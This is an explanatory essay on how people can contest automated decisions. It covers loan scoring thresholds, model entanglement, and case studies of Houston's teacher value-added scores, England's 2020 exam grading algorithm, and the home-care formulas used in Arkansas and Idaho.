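# Contesting Automated Decisions: Should a Dispute Change the System?

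## What contesting an automated decision can mean

Banks, welfare agencies, employers and online platforms use software to make decisions about individual people, or to help staff make them. These decisions include who gets a loan, which claimant owes money back and whose account stays open. Contestability is the degree to which people can dispute such a decision, or the system behind it, and get a response that can lead to a change. The decision subject is the person the system makes a decision about. The operator is the organisation that uses the system, and the developer is the organisation that built or trained it. A large bank may be both, while a small one may rent its system from a specialist firm.

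When a dispute succeeds, the operator can correct only that decision, or it can also change the operating logic, meaning the written rules, weights, thresholds or trained model that turn inputs into outputs. European law gives people a right to contest some fully automated decisions, and newer EU rules on platform work can require a company to modify its system. Whether people subject to automated decisions should in general be able to force such a change is much less settled, because it would also alter decisions about people who never complained.

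### One refused loan

*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) begins with an algorithm rejecting a woman's loan application. The lender tells her that her credit history is insufficient and her debts are too high for her income. She understands the refusal but cannot challenge it, because she has no way to check the data, try other inputs or compare herself with similar applicants. Suppose the system gave her a score of 0.73 and the lender requires 0.80, figures Stewart uses elsewhere. She could dispute several different things.

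| What she disputes | What would have to change | Who could change it | Whose decisions would move |
|---|---|---|---|
| The data about her | An entry in her file | The lender, or the credit bureau that supplied the entry, once she sends proof | Hers |
| The single outcome | The refusal | A reviewer at the lender with authority to overrule it; a court or ombudsman | Hers |
| The threshold | The figure 0.80 | The lender; a regulator or court could order it | Everyone who scores near the line |
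| The rule or trained model | The way the system computes scores | The developer, on the lender's instruction or under a legal order | Possibly every applicant's |
| The use of the system at all | Whether software scores applicants | The lender, a regulator, a court or the legislature | Every applicant's |

The applicant herself can only send proof and ask for changes. The lender's complaints desk can deal with her file and the decision to refuse her, but it probably has no say over the threshold. If the lender rents the model, even its senior managers can only stop using it or press the developer to retrain it. A court can forbid the lender to use the model, but it has neither the data nor the staff to build a better one.

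### Models, parameters and thresholds

A lender might have a written rule to refuse anyone whose debts exceed 40 per cent of income. Someone chose that limit, can give a reason for it, and can change it to 45. The lender can then list from its files exactly which refusals would become approvals.

To build a trained model, the developer instead collects records of past borrowers' incomes, debts and payment histories, and of whether each one repaid. The developer then picks a type of formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and runs a procedure that adjusts them until the formula's output matches the recorded results as closely as possible. This procedure, rather than a person, determines that a short credit history should take, say, four points off an applicant's score, and that number depends on what else is in the formula. *AI Ethics Principles in Practice* (Sanderson, Douglas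 and colleagues, 2021) reports interviews with 21 scientists and engineers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. They generally found such statistical systems harder to explain than systems built from defined rules, where an engineer can trace the reasoning behind an output.

The model's output is only a number. To get a decision, the lender compares it with a threshold, the score above or below which the system acts. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, write this as a simple test. The lender approves if

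$$\hat{p}(\tilde{x}) > \tau$$

where $\tilde{x}$ is the information the lender holds about the applicant, $\hat{p}$ is the trained model's estimate of the probability that she will repay, and $\tau$ is the threshold. They compare this actual decision with two ideals. An "epistemically correct" decision would apply the same threshold to $p(x)$, the true probability of repayment for people with her true characteristics. A "normatively correct" one would depend only on whether she would in fact repay, which the lender cannot observe in advance.

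The notation helps distinguish kinds of complaint. A mistake in her file is a gap between $\tilde{x}$ and $x$, and a badly fitted model is a gap between $\hat{p}$ and $p$. The threshold instead reflects how many good borrowers the lender will turn away to avoid bad ones, and Freiesleben and colleagues call setting it an ethical decision. Suppose a hundred applicants each have an accurate score of 0.73. Seventy-three would repay, but the lender refuses all hundred. For those seventy-three, the decision is normatively wrong although nothing in the system is broken. So a wrong outcome does not by itself prove that the model is bad, and an operator can grant an appeal without admitting that the model needs repair.

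### How far the proposals reach

The phrase "contestability by design" comes from legal scholarship on the European right to human intervention. In *Human Intervention in Automated Decision-Making*, Almada (2019) argued that people often lack the information they need to use this right, and that the person who intervenes may bring biases of their own. Almada therefore argued that means of contesting a decision should be required at every stage of a system's life, starting with its first design. At a minimum, users and third parties should be able "to effectively seek human intervention in a given automated decision" (quoted in *Designing for Contestation*, 2021). This minimum applies to individual decisions and does not oblige anyone to change the system once it is running. The more ambitious part of the proposal applies before launch, when a representative group of the people the system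 will affect could argue with developers about which data to use and how to model them, which opens the system's operating logic to dispute.

Alfrink (2024), in *Contestable Artificial Intelligence*, a doctoral thesis on public-sector systems at Delft, took the idea across the whole life of a system. From 19 publications Alfrink extracted five features that a contestable system should have and six practices that its developers should follow. Several of them stop at the decision. Staff can override an output, a decision subject can request human review, and an explanation gives that person something to argue with. Others do touch the logic:

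- Before launch, affected people take part in choosing data and modelling assumptions, an approach that Alfrink calls agonistic because it expects conflict and makes room for it.
- After launch, developers treat appeals and corrections as signals for further training, so that a run of successful complaints can shift the parameters.

Built-in safeguards fall somewhere in between. A second, independent system might check each output and send disagreements to a person, which changes the results without retraining the first model. Alfrink presents all this as a starting point for testing. The feedback route has a gap, because the developer can still decide which complaints go into training and what to do if the retrained model is no better. People who complain can therefore contribute to a change but cannot insist on one.

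Parking enforcement in Amsterdam, one of Alfrink's cases, shows how much an operator can change without altering a model. Camera cars photograph number plates, and software checks whether the driver has paid. It became clear only after the first deployment that some stops, such as unloading at the kerb, might deserve an exemption. The city then added a human check on every suspected violation and a web page where drivers can view the photographs and object. These changes benefit every later driver, not only those who complained, and the plate-recognition software can stay as it was.

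Most American proposals for regulating AI try to govern whole systems in advance, for example through audits and impact assessments. In *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), Kaminski and Urban argue for adding an individual right to contest AI decisions. They would base it on due process, the principle that someone who stands to lose something important should have notice and a chance to be heard, and adapt that principle to cover private companies as well. They sort possible versions of the right on two scales, one from precise rules (such as an answer within thirty days) to open standards (such as a fair hearing), and the other from procedure alone to substantive rights, where the law also settles what counts as a winning argument. They also examine existing schemes, including the dispute process for credit card charges and the takedown procedure for online copyright.

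In all four of the resulting archetypes, the individual contests a decision. A strong substantive right might make repeated losses so expensive that a lender repairs its model, but that would be the lender's choice. Kaminski and Urban rely mainly on regulation, which they want to keep alongside the right, to govern the system. Almada and Alfrink give affected people a say in the system's logic, mainly before launch, while Kaminski and Urban give them an enforceable claim against the decision. None of them spells out a right to make the operator change a running system.

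### Why engineers resist changing one part

Sculley, Holt and colleagues, engineers at Google, warned in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015) that the quick wins of machine learning bring heavy maintenance costs later. One source of these costs is entanglement, which they sum up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything" (CACE). In a model with input features $x_1$ to $x_n$, for example, a change in the distribution of values in $x_1$ may change the importance, weights or use of all the remaining features. Adding or removing a feature can have the same effect. They extend the principle to the settings of the training procedure, the selection of data and "essentially every other possible tweak".

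In a simplified version of the loan example, the lender's model averages two inputs, income and savings, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Our applicant has an income value of 0.86 and a savings value of 0.60, so she scores 0.73. She argues that savings should not count, perhaps because people who support relatives cannot save, and she wins. The developer removes savings and fits the model again. Because income and savings rose and fell together among past borrowers, the new model gives income nearly all the weight that savings had, and the score becomes roughly the income value alone. She now scores 0.86 and gets her loan. Another applicant, who never heard of the dispute, has an income value of 0.72 and a savings value of 0.92. His score falls from 0.82 to 0.72, and he loses a loan he would have had.

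Anyone can work this out on paper when there are two inputs, but with hundreds of inputs and a formula that is not a simple sum, the developer has to run the new model on old cases to find out who moved. The threshold may also need to change. Sculley and colleagues point out that people often set thresholds by hand, and that the old threshold may no longer be valid after a model updates on new data. If a retrained model gives everyone higher scores, more people will pass 0.80 than the lender intended.

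The principle applies more to some complaints in the table than to others. Correcting her file or reversing her refusal changes nobody else's score. Lowering the threshold to 0.70 affects other people predictably. Applicants who score between 0.70 and 0.80 get loans, and no scores change, at least until the lender trains its next model on the new borrowers' repayments. Only changing the model itself has the unpredictable, widespread effects that CACE describes. Researchers have been trying to limit those effects, for instance by directly editing selected parameters in language models.

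CACE ("changing anything changes everything") is a limited argument against forced changes, because operators change their models anyway. Sanderson and colleagues' interviewees regarded recalibration on new data as a minimum for a medical risk model and said that some systems need complete rebuilding. Each such update can reverse decisions about people who never complained, and operators accept this as maintenance. Sculley and colleagues suggest splitting a task among separate models where it divides naturally, and watching for shifts in each group's predictions as they occur. An operator that monitors predictions this way can measure the effects of a demanded change before adopting it. CACE does mean, however, that a developer can't promise to remove one disputed factor and leave everyone else's result untouched.

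Choices made at the start of a project can be a more practical obstacle. One CSIRO researcher told Sanderson and colleagues that when a result depends on these choices, the team cannot simply "run things again with different assumptions and choices". Letting a user overrule a recommendation was far easier. In one clinical system, doctors could pass a patient on to the next stage of review even if the software had not flagged the patient as high risk.

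### Appeal, human review and recourse

Most alternatives to changing the system address its outputs. In an appeal, the decision subject asks for one decision to be reconsidered. In human review, a person with the authority to change the result reconsiders it. Both can lead to a post-hoc correction, which fixes an output after the fact without changing the system's operating logic. They are faster than retraining and don't affect other applicants, and a reviewer can consider information that the model has no input for.

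Challenges by individuals can also help the operator discover systemic errors, and *Recommendations for Government Development and Use of Advanced Automated Systems* (Landau, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) treats them as a valuable way to do so. Which errors they reveal depends on who complains. *Designing for Contestation* describes a survey of social media users in which 245 people chose not to appeal against a platform's action, some because they did not know how and some because they expected no reply. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* argues that people with more money and education will tend to appeal more, so uncorrected errors will accumulate among disadvantaged people. It favours a right to a well-calibrated system, enforced by mandatory audits. Under that right, an auditor, rather than the person who lost, would challenge the system's operating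 logic.

Stewart lists five points at which an appeal can fail: the person never learns the reason for the decision; she learns it but cannot test it; she has evidence but nowhere to take it; a forum exists but has no standards for deciding; or she wins and nothing changes, as when a credit bureau admits an error but does not update the record. Stewart also collected 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions from 2012 to 2025. Among those that had ended, people with at least some access to evidence about the system won 101 of 109, and people with none won 1 of 11. Stewart coded the cases alone and warns that strong cases are probably the ones that obtain evidence, so the gap does not measure how much access would help everyone else. The wins also don't show whether systems changed, because Stewart counts a settlement of $50,000 or more as a success, and a company can pay that without changing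 its software.

Recourse differs from contestability, though the two often share a name. Recourse is advice on what a person could change about herself to get a different decision next time, such as paying off one debt and waiting six months before applying again. Freiesleben and colleagues separate the two by their starting assumption. Recourse assumes the refusal is right and helps the applicant become someone the lender would approve, while contestability assumes the refusal may be wrong and looks for evidence that would overturn it. For example, advice on saving more does not help an applicant whose file wrongly contains another person's court judgment.

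They then ask what evidence should move a lender that is committed to its own standards, and conclude that the usual explanations of a model's output are too weak. Such explanations can reveal that the model errs somewhere near the applicant's case, which is true of most models and compatible with its being right about her. Three other kinds of evidence can do more:

- **Incorrect data.** She proves her true details, and the model's own output for them is an approval. To find this out she needs to see her data and to be able to try other inputs.
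- **Conflicting models.** The developer could have produced many equally good models from the same data by making different arbitrary choices, such as the random starting point for training. If 30 in 100 of them would approve her and 70 would refuse, the chance that a model picked from among them is wrong about her is at least 30 per cent, provided her data are correct.
- **Overruling evidence.** She brings a fact that the model has no input for, much as a student whom software accuses of cheating might produce handwritten drafts.

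Freiesleben and colleagues consider only the reversal of decisions and deliberately set aside disputes about how a system is built. This restriction gives them workable definitions. But in the case of the conflicting models, the applicant's evidence concerns the trained model itself, whose decision about her may be an accident of training. She can still only get her own decision reversed, and the next applicant in the same position is assessed by the same model.

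### What the Australian submissions asked for

In April 2019 the Australian government invited comments on a draft set of ethical principles for AI. Under Principle 7, anyone affected by an algorithm should have an efficient process to challenge its "use or output". Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Conceptualising Contestability*, read the 116 published submissions and analysed the 65 that dealt with contesting or redress. Companies and academics wrote most of them, so they are a better guide to what the organisations likely to run such processes had in mind than to what welfare claimants or loan applicants want.

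Many submissions wanted people to be able to contest more than the draft proposed, including how an operator deploys a system and the part staff play in it, effects on whole groups such as discrimination, and the design of the algorithm (its features, training data and decision rules). Microsoft thought the word "algorithm" was too narrow and preferred "AI system". Some submissions asked for class actions, arguing that a system is likely to affect people as members of a group. The Victorian Information Commissioner's office wanted people to be able to contest a system that might affect them in future. A number of submissions conceded that an individual would struggle to challenge a design that only specialists can understand.

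Most submissions favoured existing review procedures. The Law Council of Australia proposed internal review of a government decision, then an independent regulator, then the courts. National Australia Bank saw no reason to treat decisions by AI differently from decisions by people, and worried that a human who remakes a contested decision may introduce bias. Adobe noted that internal review could be a heavy burden on small firms. Only a few submissions suggested new approaches. Deakin University thought that challenges to an algorithm's design might need new institutions, and the AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, wanted due process built into the systems. Most submissions thus envisaged a human reviewing a decision after it was made. That procedure is designed for single decisions, but many submissions called for people to be able to dispute training data and decision rules.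 Lyons and colleagues add that few submissions considered whether review methods designed to catch human error would suit software.

For four years, the Australian government ran an automated scheme, now known as robo-debt, that matched welfare payments against tax returns and sent out debt notices. It pressed recipients to prove that they owed nothing, although the law required the government to prove the debt. People could appeal to a tribunal, and some won on grounds that applied to the whole scheme. The government kept sending notices, many to people who never appealed, until a class action led it to concede that the scheme was unlawful and agree to refunds.

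## Teacher scores in Houston and exam grades in England

The Australian government could cancel one robo-debt notice without changing any others. Some systems, however, score people against one another, so correcting one result changes the results of people who never complained. The school district in Houston, Texas, gave this as a reason for refusing to recalculate individual teachers' scores. England's exam regulator gave a similar reason in 2020 for refusing to hear pupils' appeals about how their schools had ranked them. Both disputes ended the use of the system instead of repairing it.

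### How Houston scored its teachers

From the 2011–12 school year, the Houston Independent School District appraised teachers on their classroom practice, their professional conduct and their pupils' progress in standardised tests. Progress counted for half of the appraisal from 2012 to 2014 and for 30 per cent in 2014–15. The district measured it with the Educational Value-Added Assessment System (EVAAS), which it licensed from the software company SAS. EVAAS is a value-added model, a statistical method that tries to isolate how much a teacher contributed to the growth in pupils' scores. In 2014 the Houston Federation of Teachers, a union with more than 6,100 members, and a group of teachers sued the district. Magistrate Judge Stephen Smith of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas described the scoring in detail in his *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017).

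EVAAS compared the average growth in test scores among a teacher's pupils with the statewide average for pupils in the same grade or course. The software then divided the teacher's score by its standard error, a measure of how far chance alone might have moved it:

$$\text{Teacher Gain Index} = \frac{\text{value-added score}}{\text{standard error of that score}}$$

Cut-offs at −2, −1, 1 and 2 divided this index into five ratings. A teacher at 2 or more was rated "well above" expectations, and one between −1 and 1 showed "no detectable difference" from the average. A teacher between −2 and −1 was rated "below", and one under −2 was rated "well below".

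The bottom cut-off mattered most for people's jobs. In 2012 the district added low value-added scores to its grounds for not renewing a contract. It also set a goal of keeping no more than 15 per cent of the teachers it rated ineffective. The cut-off for "ineffective" in its board's monitoring system was −2.00. Whether the district met the goal then counted in its principals' appraisals. In the three school years from 2011 to 2014, the district "exited" 20.3, 24.4 and 25.0 per cent of the teachers rated ineffective.

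The district said it dismissed nobody because of scores alone, but Smith thought the record indicated otherwise. The union's president had identified twelve members who lost their continuing contracts over low scores. All twelve resigned, retired or moved to other posts without going through termination proceedings, so no hearing examiner tested their scores.

A hearing might not have helped the teachers much. SAS treated its algorithms and software as trade secrets and would not show them to teachers or the district, which did not audit the scores it received. Teachers got a general description of the method, a list of the pupils linked to them and the share of each pupil's teaching credited to them. The district conceded that nobody could reproduce a score from this information. The union's expert could not reproduce the scores either, though he had far more access to the code than any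 teacher would get.

### One correction and everyone else's score

The district acknowledged that mistakes could occur. Its list of frequently asked questions included "Why can't my value-added analysis be recalculated?" The district replied that it could rerun the analysis only for the entire district, that it would have to pay for it again, and that "this re-analysis has the potential to change all other teachers' reports".

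Judge Smith was troubled that cost came before accuracy, but he was more concerned about what he called the system's "house-of-cards fragility". One teacher's wrong score could alter every other teacher's, so a teacher would need the data behind everyone's scores to verify her own.

A simplified example shows how correcting one teacher's score can change another's rating. Suppose 100 teachers each have a raw score, and the system reports that score minus the average of the hundred. (The real EVAAS compares teachers with a statewide average and adjusts for the standard error, and the district gave no figure in its answer for how far other scores would move.) The system has credited one teacher, Ana, with the wrong pupils, and correcting this raises her raw score by 10. The average rises by 10/100, or 0.1, so Ana's reported score goes up by 9.9 and the other 99 teachers each lose 0.1. Ben's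 score falls from −1.95 to −2.05, which moves him into the "well below" category although nothing about his pupils or his teaching has changed.

An error of 10 points is huge on a scale where 2 separates the best teachers from the average. A correction of one point would lower the others by only 0.01. A larger comparison group also shrinks the shift, but it does not make the problem go away. With 10,000 teachers, Ana's correction would cost each of the others just 0.001, yet there would be a hundred times as many teachers who might be standing next to the line. In general, a correction of size $\delta$ among $N$ teachers lowers the rest by $\delta/N$. If scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the number who cross −2 is about

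$$N \times 0.054 \times \frac{\delta}{N} = 0.054\,\delta$$

where 0.054 is the height of the curve at that point. The size of the group cancels out. On average, one teacher would drop below the line for every two corrections of 10 points, or for every nineteen corrections of one point. Corrections that lower a flattering score would lift about as many teachers back over it.

Ana's appeal lowered Ben's score, but by the system's own method his old score was too high. Ana's raw score had been too low, which pulled down the average and made Ben look better than he should have. The rerun corrects all hundred scores. The changes that the CACE principle warns about are different, because they can turn a good decision about a bystander into a bad one. If the district had refused to rerun the analysis, Ben would have kept a score that was too high, and Ana would have kept one that was very wrong.

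Ben still has a fair complaint about the cutoff. The index divides by the standard error, so a shift of 0.1 is a tenth of the uncertainty already in his score. The union's expert saw no meaningful difference between a teacher at −2.01 and one at −1.99, although they received different ratings. If a score near −2 led only to a closer look at the teacher's classroom work, a shift of this size would only inconvenience Ben. The rerun is dangerous to him because the district had tied a goal for removing teachers to a single point on a noisy scale.

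The district could also have made a post-hoc correction, changing only Ana's score. Ben's score would then be 0.1 too high, and the two teachers would be on slightly different scales, but an inconsistency of 0.1 is worth accepting to remove an error of 10. Ben may also have made plans based on his report, which is some reason to leave it as it was.

### What the Houston court decided

The district had asked for summary judgment, which ends a claim without a trial if no reasonable jury could find for the other side. Judge Smith refused it on one claim and granted it on the rest.

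Only the procedural due process claim survived. Most of the teachers had a constitutionally protected interest in keeping their jobs, at least for the length of their contracts. Under earlier rulings in the same federal circuit, the district had to tell a teacher the cause of her dismissal in enough detail to let her show any error. Smith relied on a 1982 case about two air traffic controllers whom the government had dismissed for drug use after their urine samples had been destroyed. The appeals court held that the controllers should have been able to test the samples themselves. Smith thought the teachers' argument was stronger in one respect, because a drug test detects a physical substance by an accepted method, while EVAAS purports to measure "effectiveness" by a method that academics dispute. The district argued that the score was only one factor a hearing officer might consider, but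 Smith did not believe an officer could freely disregard it, given the district's goal of removing low scorers.

The remaining claims went further into the system's operating logic, and they failed:

- **Irrationality.** The teachers argued that EVAAS was biased against some kinds of classroom, volatile from year to year and at odds with other measures of teaching. The constitutional test asks only whether a policymaker could rationally think the tool serves a legitimate goal. One of the teachers' own experts had agreed that the scores correlate with effectiveness, if effectiveness means a teacher's causal effect on test growth. Governments may use "blunt tools", Smith wrote.
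- **Vagueness.** Teachers knew that a low score could cost them their jobs and knew roughly what the score measured. A rule can be prone to error without being too vague.
- **Equal protection.** The teachers said that supervisors had to bring their ratings of classroom practice into line with EVAAS. Smith did not see how this sorted teachers into classes, and he had already found that the system passed the rationality test.

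The law therefore gave the teachers a claim to check the arithmetic but almost none to a better model. Smith defined an accurate score narrowly, as one that SAS had calculated correctly by its own method from the right data, and he treated whether the method measures good teaching as a separate question. Even this narrow claim threatened the whole policy, because a teacher could not check her score without SAS's trade secrets and everyone else's data. The district argued that due process did not entitle her to put SAS out of business. Smith agreed, but he concluded that the district could not violate its employees' rights to protect those secrets, so the proper remedy was to drop the policy and leave the secrets intact.

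The lawsuit did not require anyone to improve EVAAS. The district had already let its contract with SAS lapse in 2016, though it told the court that it was still considering value-added models, including EVAAS. Andy Dewey, a plaintiff and retired teacher, told Courthouse News that the district had not ruled out a similar system. The parties settled in October 2017 without a trial. *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers' Union Over Value-Added Scores* (Loewus, 2017) reports that the district agreed to stop using "unverifiable" value-added scores as a basis for termination and to pay $237,000 in legal fees.

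The American Federation of Teachers, the Houston union's national parent, described the promise in *Federal Suit Settlement* as lasting as long as a teacher cannot independently test or challenge the score. By that description, the district could still dismiss people using a model that teachers could test and challenge. The Houston union's president thought this made no practical difference, since the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard. The district also agreed to set up a panel of teachers and district representatives to discuss the appraisal process and make recommendations, which gave teachers a say in the next system but no power to decide. The teachers had not asked for damages, and none of the terms the federation announced gave anything to those who had already left.

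### How England awarded grades without exams

In March 2020 the British government cancelled that summer's exams because of the coronavirus. These included GCSEs, which pupils in England take at about 16, and A levels, which they take at about 18 and universities use for admission. Ministers asked the exam regulator, Ofqual, for calculated grades with a distribution similar to that of other years. For each subject, schools sent in the grade they thought each pupil would most likely have achieved and a ranking of the pupils from strongest to weakest.

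The schools' grades were generous. If the exam boards had awarded them, the share of A-level entries with the top grade, A*, would have risen from 7.7 per cent in 2019 to 13.9 per cent, and the share with a B or better from 51.1 to about 65 per cent. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed had predicted how pupils would do on a good day. Some schools were also more generous than others, so pupils at cautious schools stood to lose. Ofqual decided to use a statistical model to set how many of each grade a school received, and the ranking to determine which pupils got them.

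Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) explains the method with an imaginary school entering 35 pupils for one subject. For each grade, the calculation is

$$P = c + r\,(q - p)$$

Here $c$ is the share of the school's pupils who got that grade or better in 2017–19. The terms $q$ and $p$ are the shares expected nationally, based on earlier exam results, for this year's pupils and for the past ones. The difference $q - p$ raises the school's allowance if this year's group is stronger and lowers it if the group is weaker. The term $r$ shrinks that adjustment if many pupils' earlier results are missing. For A*, $c$ is 6.7 per cent and the adjustment is 0.89 × (6.5 − 5.2), or about 1.2 points. The prediction is therefore 7.9 per cent, or 2.8 of 35 pupils, which rounds to three.

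| Grade | Past pupils with this grade (of 89) | Predicted share in 2020 with this grade or better | 2020 ranks that get this grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| A* | 6 | 7.9% | 1–3 |
| A | 11 | 22.7% | 4–8 |
| B | 21 | 47.5% | 9–17 |
| C | 28 | 79.1% | 18–28 |
| D | 13 | 92.3% | 29–32 |
| E | 6 | 96.9% | 33–34 |
| U (ungraded) | 4 | 100% | 35 |

This calculation does not use the grades that teachers proposed. The pupil in fourth place gets an A even if her teachers were sure of an A*, and the pupil in last place fails because a few pupils failed in earlier years. To move the fourth-placed pupil up to third, the school has to move another pupil down to fourth, and that pupil loses the A*. In Houston one correction slightly lowered everyone's score, whereas here it would lower one identifiable classmate's result by a whole grade.

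These grades were provisional, and a further step made each school's results depend on those of other schools. The exam boards gave each pupil an artificial mark based on her position within her grade, then set national cut-offs on those marks so that results for the whole country came close to a national prediction. The pupils nearest a grade boundary were the first to change grade.

The model worked poorly for small groups, so Ofqual used the teachers' grades there. Pupils in very small groups got their teachers' grades unchanged, and those in somewhat larger ones got a blend of the teachers' and the model's grades. About 70 per cent of the schools offering A-level German had groups small enough for the teachers' grades to be used unchanged, compared with 9 per cent in mathematics. The limit on grades was therefore a policy that Ofqual could relax, and had already relaxed for some pupils.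 Even before these results were withdrawn, the share of A-level grades at A and above was 2.4 percentage points higher than in 2019.

### Which appeals Ofqual allowed

Ofqual had consulted the public in April on who should be able to appeal, and more than 12,600 people and organisations replied. Of those who answered, 26 per cent agreed with its proposal to allow no appeals against the operation of the model, and 46 per cent disagreed. Support was below 20 per cent among students and parents. Ofqual went ahead anyway, and gave its reasons in *Exceptional arrangements for exam grading and assessment in 2020* (2020).

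One reason was that each successful appeal over a pupil's ranking could lead to another. If one pupil moved up, at least one other would move down and need a chance to appeal too. Ofqual also thought that no outsider could tell whether a teacher's judgement was right, since the pupils had taken no common test. It feared that adjusting the model for one school would be unfair to pupils at all the others. It accepted that some pupils would have beaten the model's prediction and that some teachers could be confident of knowing which ones. But it saw no reliable way to tell these teachers from those who were merely hopeful, so it would not take teachers' views into account.

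The chain reaction is the weakest of these arguments, because Ofqual had already found a way to stop it. For the appeals it did allow, Ofqual barred exam boards from lowering the grade of any pupil not involved, a rule that 85 per cent of respondents supported. The same rule could have covered a pupil who won a higher ranking after results day. Her school would have ended up with one A* too many, but Ofqual was already accepting similar slight inconsistencies for small classes. The lack of common evidence is a more serious problem, and this rule would not have solved it.

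On the day A-level results came out, 13 August, Ofqual's *Student guide to appeals and malpractice or maladministration complaints* (2020) still ruled out appeals against a teacher's grade or ranking. A school could appeal if it had submitted the wrong data, or if the exam board had used the wrong data or passed on the wrong grade. It could also argue that its past results were a poor guide to 2020, for instance because a single-sex school had begun to admit both sexes, a flood or fire had affected one year's results, or its 2020 pupils were unusually able. Pupils could not appeal themselves, but they could ask their school to appeal, and they could complain of bias or discrimination if they had evidence.

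Just before results day, ministers also promised an appeal based on mock exams, which schools set as practice. This was hard to reconcile with Ofqual's position that no usable evidence about individuals existed.

Pursuit's *What is the law when AI makes the 'decisions'?* (2021), a commentary on both cases, asks on what grounds a person can contest a decision if the algorithm did exactly what its designers intended. Houston's teachers could not answer this because they could not see the calculation. Pupils in England could see much of how their grades were calculated, because Ofqual had published the formula and, after results day, pupils could ask their schools for their ranking. A pupil could work out exactly why she had a B and still have no grounds for appeal, because the exam board had made no mistake.

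### Why the grades were withdrawn for everyone

The model lowered about 40 per cent of A-level results from what teachers had proposed, and poorer pupils were disproportionately affected, according to HuffPost UK's *Gavin Williamson Overruled Advice Not To Cancel Exams, Says Ofqual Chair*. Ofqual had found no evidence that the process introduced bias. These findings are compatible, because if teachers had been more generous to poorer pupils, removing that generosity would lower their grades more often without widening the gap seen in earlier years. Overall, 96.4 per cent of final grades were within one grade of the teacher's. When Ofqual tried the method on 2019 data, predictions in 51 of 55 A-level subjects were within one grade of the real result for more than 90 per cent of pupils. But one grade can decide whether a university honours its offer, so this accuracy was little comfort to pupils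 who had just missed their places.

The system lasted four days. On 17 August Ofqual's chair, Roger Taylor, announced that every pupil would get the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated one, including for the GCSE results due later that week. Taylor (2020), in *Statement from Roger Taylor, Chair, Ofqual*, apologised for the anguish caused to pupils and for the burden that appeals had placed on schools. In the government's announcement that day, *GCSE and A level students to receive centre assessment grades* (2020), the education secretary, Gavin Williamson, said there was more unfairness than an appeals process could reasonably resolve. This is a practical argument for changing a system instead of correcting its decisions one by one. The disputed cases made up 40 per cent of A-level results, more than a quarter of a million, and for each one a school would have had to collect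 evidence and an exam board would have had to read it.

Nobody's grade went down, but a pupil who had kept her A under the model now competed for limited university places with many more pupils who had one. The government said it would lift its temporary cap on student numbers and set up a taskforce to help universities find room. The decision also restored the advantage of having an optimistic teacher, which the model was meant to remove.

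Taylor later told the House of Commons Education Committee that the fundamental mistake was to believe the public would ever accept this way of awarding grades. He added in a written statement, reported in Research Live's *Using statistical models for exam results ‘impossible task', says Ofqual chair*, that a "better" algorithm would not have made the results much more acceptable. He had an interest in saying so, but Ofqual's reasoning in May supports him. The schools' past results and the rankings contained no information about how a particular pupil would have done on the day, and a more sophisticated formula could not have supplied it. Ofqual had first advised the government to hold exams with social distancing.

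FE Week reported that the promised appeal on mock results was dropped after the withdrawal. Pupils still could not appeal against their teachers' judgement, which now determined most of the disputed grades. Ofqual's *Appeals for GCSE, AS and A level* (2020) counted 3,570 appeals by mid-November, and exam boards had upheld about 80 per cent of them. More than nine in ten concerned a school's error in the data it had sent. The appeals changed 4,650 grades out of roughly six million.

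## Home-care hours in Arkansas and Idaho

Arkansas and Idaho used formulas that assessed each disabled person separately, so correcting one person's result did not change anyone else's. England's exam regulator, by contrast, could not raise one pupil's ranking without lowering another's. Both states ran their programmes under Medicaid, the American public health insurance scheme for people with low incomes. Medicaid lets states pay for home care for people who would otherwise qualify for a nursing home or another institution. Arkansas's formula set weekly hours of help, and Idaho's set a yearly budget.

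### How Arkansas turned answers into hours

Arkansas's programme, ARChoices, pays caregivers to help older people and adults with physical disabilities with tasks such as bathing and dressing. Legal Aid of Arkansas' *ARChoices*, a handout from about 2017 by lawyers who represent people on low incomes, describes how the assessment changed. Until 2013 a nurse visited, asked about 30 questions and decided on a number of hours. From 2013 the nurse asked more than 280 questions but still decided. In 2016 the state replaced the nurse's decision with a set of rules called Resource Utilization Groups (RUGs), which worked as follows:

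1. The nurse rated how much help the person needed with each activity, such as eating or turning over in bed, from 0 (independent) to 6 (total dependence). She also recorded diagnoses such as multiple sclerosis, treatments such as dialysis, and problems such as weight loss or fever.
2. A vendor's software applied the rules, which fill 16 printed pages, and put the person in one of 23 groups.
3. Each group had a fixed number of weekly hours, which the state's Department of Human Services had chosen in advance.
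4. The department wrote those hours into a care plan and sent it to the person with an 18-page report of the assessment.

A single point could change the result, according to a 2021 news report by Erin McCormick reproduced in the AI Incident Database. People in the top group could receive 81 hours of care a week, but nobody had qualified for it by September 2016. In November, only 158 people were in the group that received 46 hours, although the old programme for disabled adults had allowed up to 56.

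In a May 2016 review, the department found that 47 per cent of recipients, about 4,000 people, had lost hours. Seven people who later sued said their hours had fallen by an average of 43 per cent, according to Justia's summary of their case, *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*. They described going without food, staying in soiled clothing and missing treatment.

### How Idaho calculated a budget

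Idaho's programme served about 3,600 adults with developmental disabilities, such as Down's syndrome and autism. The US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2012) explains the calculation. An assessor filled in a six-page inventory of the person's needs and entered the answers into a computer. The software started from a sum called the constant, then added or subtracted a dollar amount for each answer. For one plaintiff, K.C., it subtracted an amount for her age and added one for her living situation:

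$$24{,}476.75 - 3{,}190.68 + 8{,}881.87 = 30{,}167.94$$

Other answers then raised or lowered this total. The software also produced a lower and an upper version of each budget, and used one of them if the main figure differed by more than 25 per cent from the previous year's budget. In the state health department's example of this rule, a person had a main figure of $40,800, a lower version of $24,000 and an upper version of $57,600.

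| Last year's budget | Change to the main figure | Budget the person gets |
|---|---|---|
| $62,000 | −34% | $57,600 |
| $52,000 | −22% | $40,800 |
| $32,000 | +28% | $24,000 |

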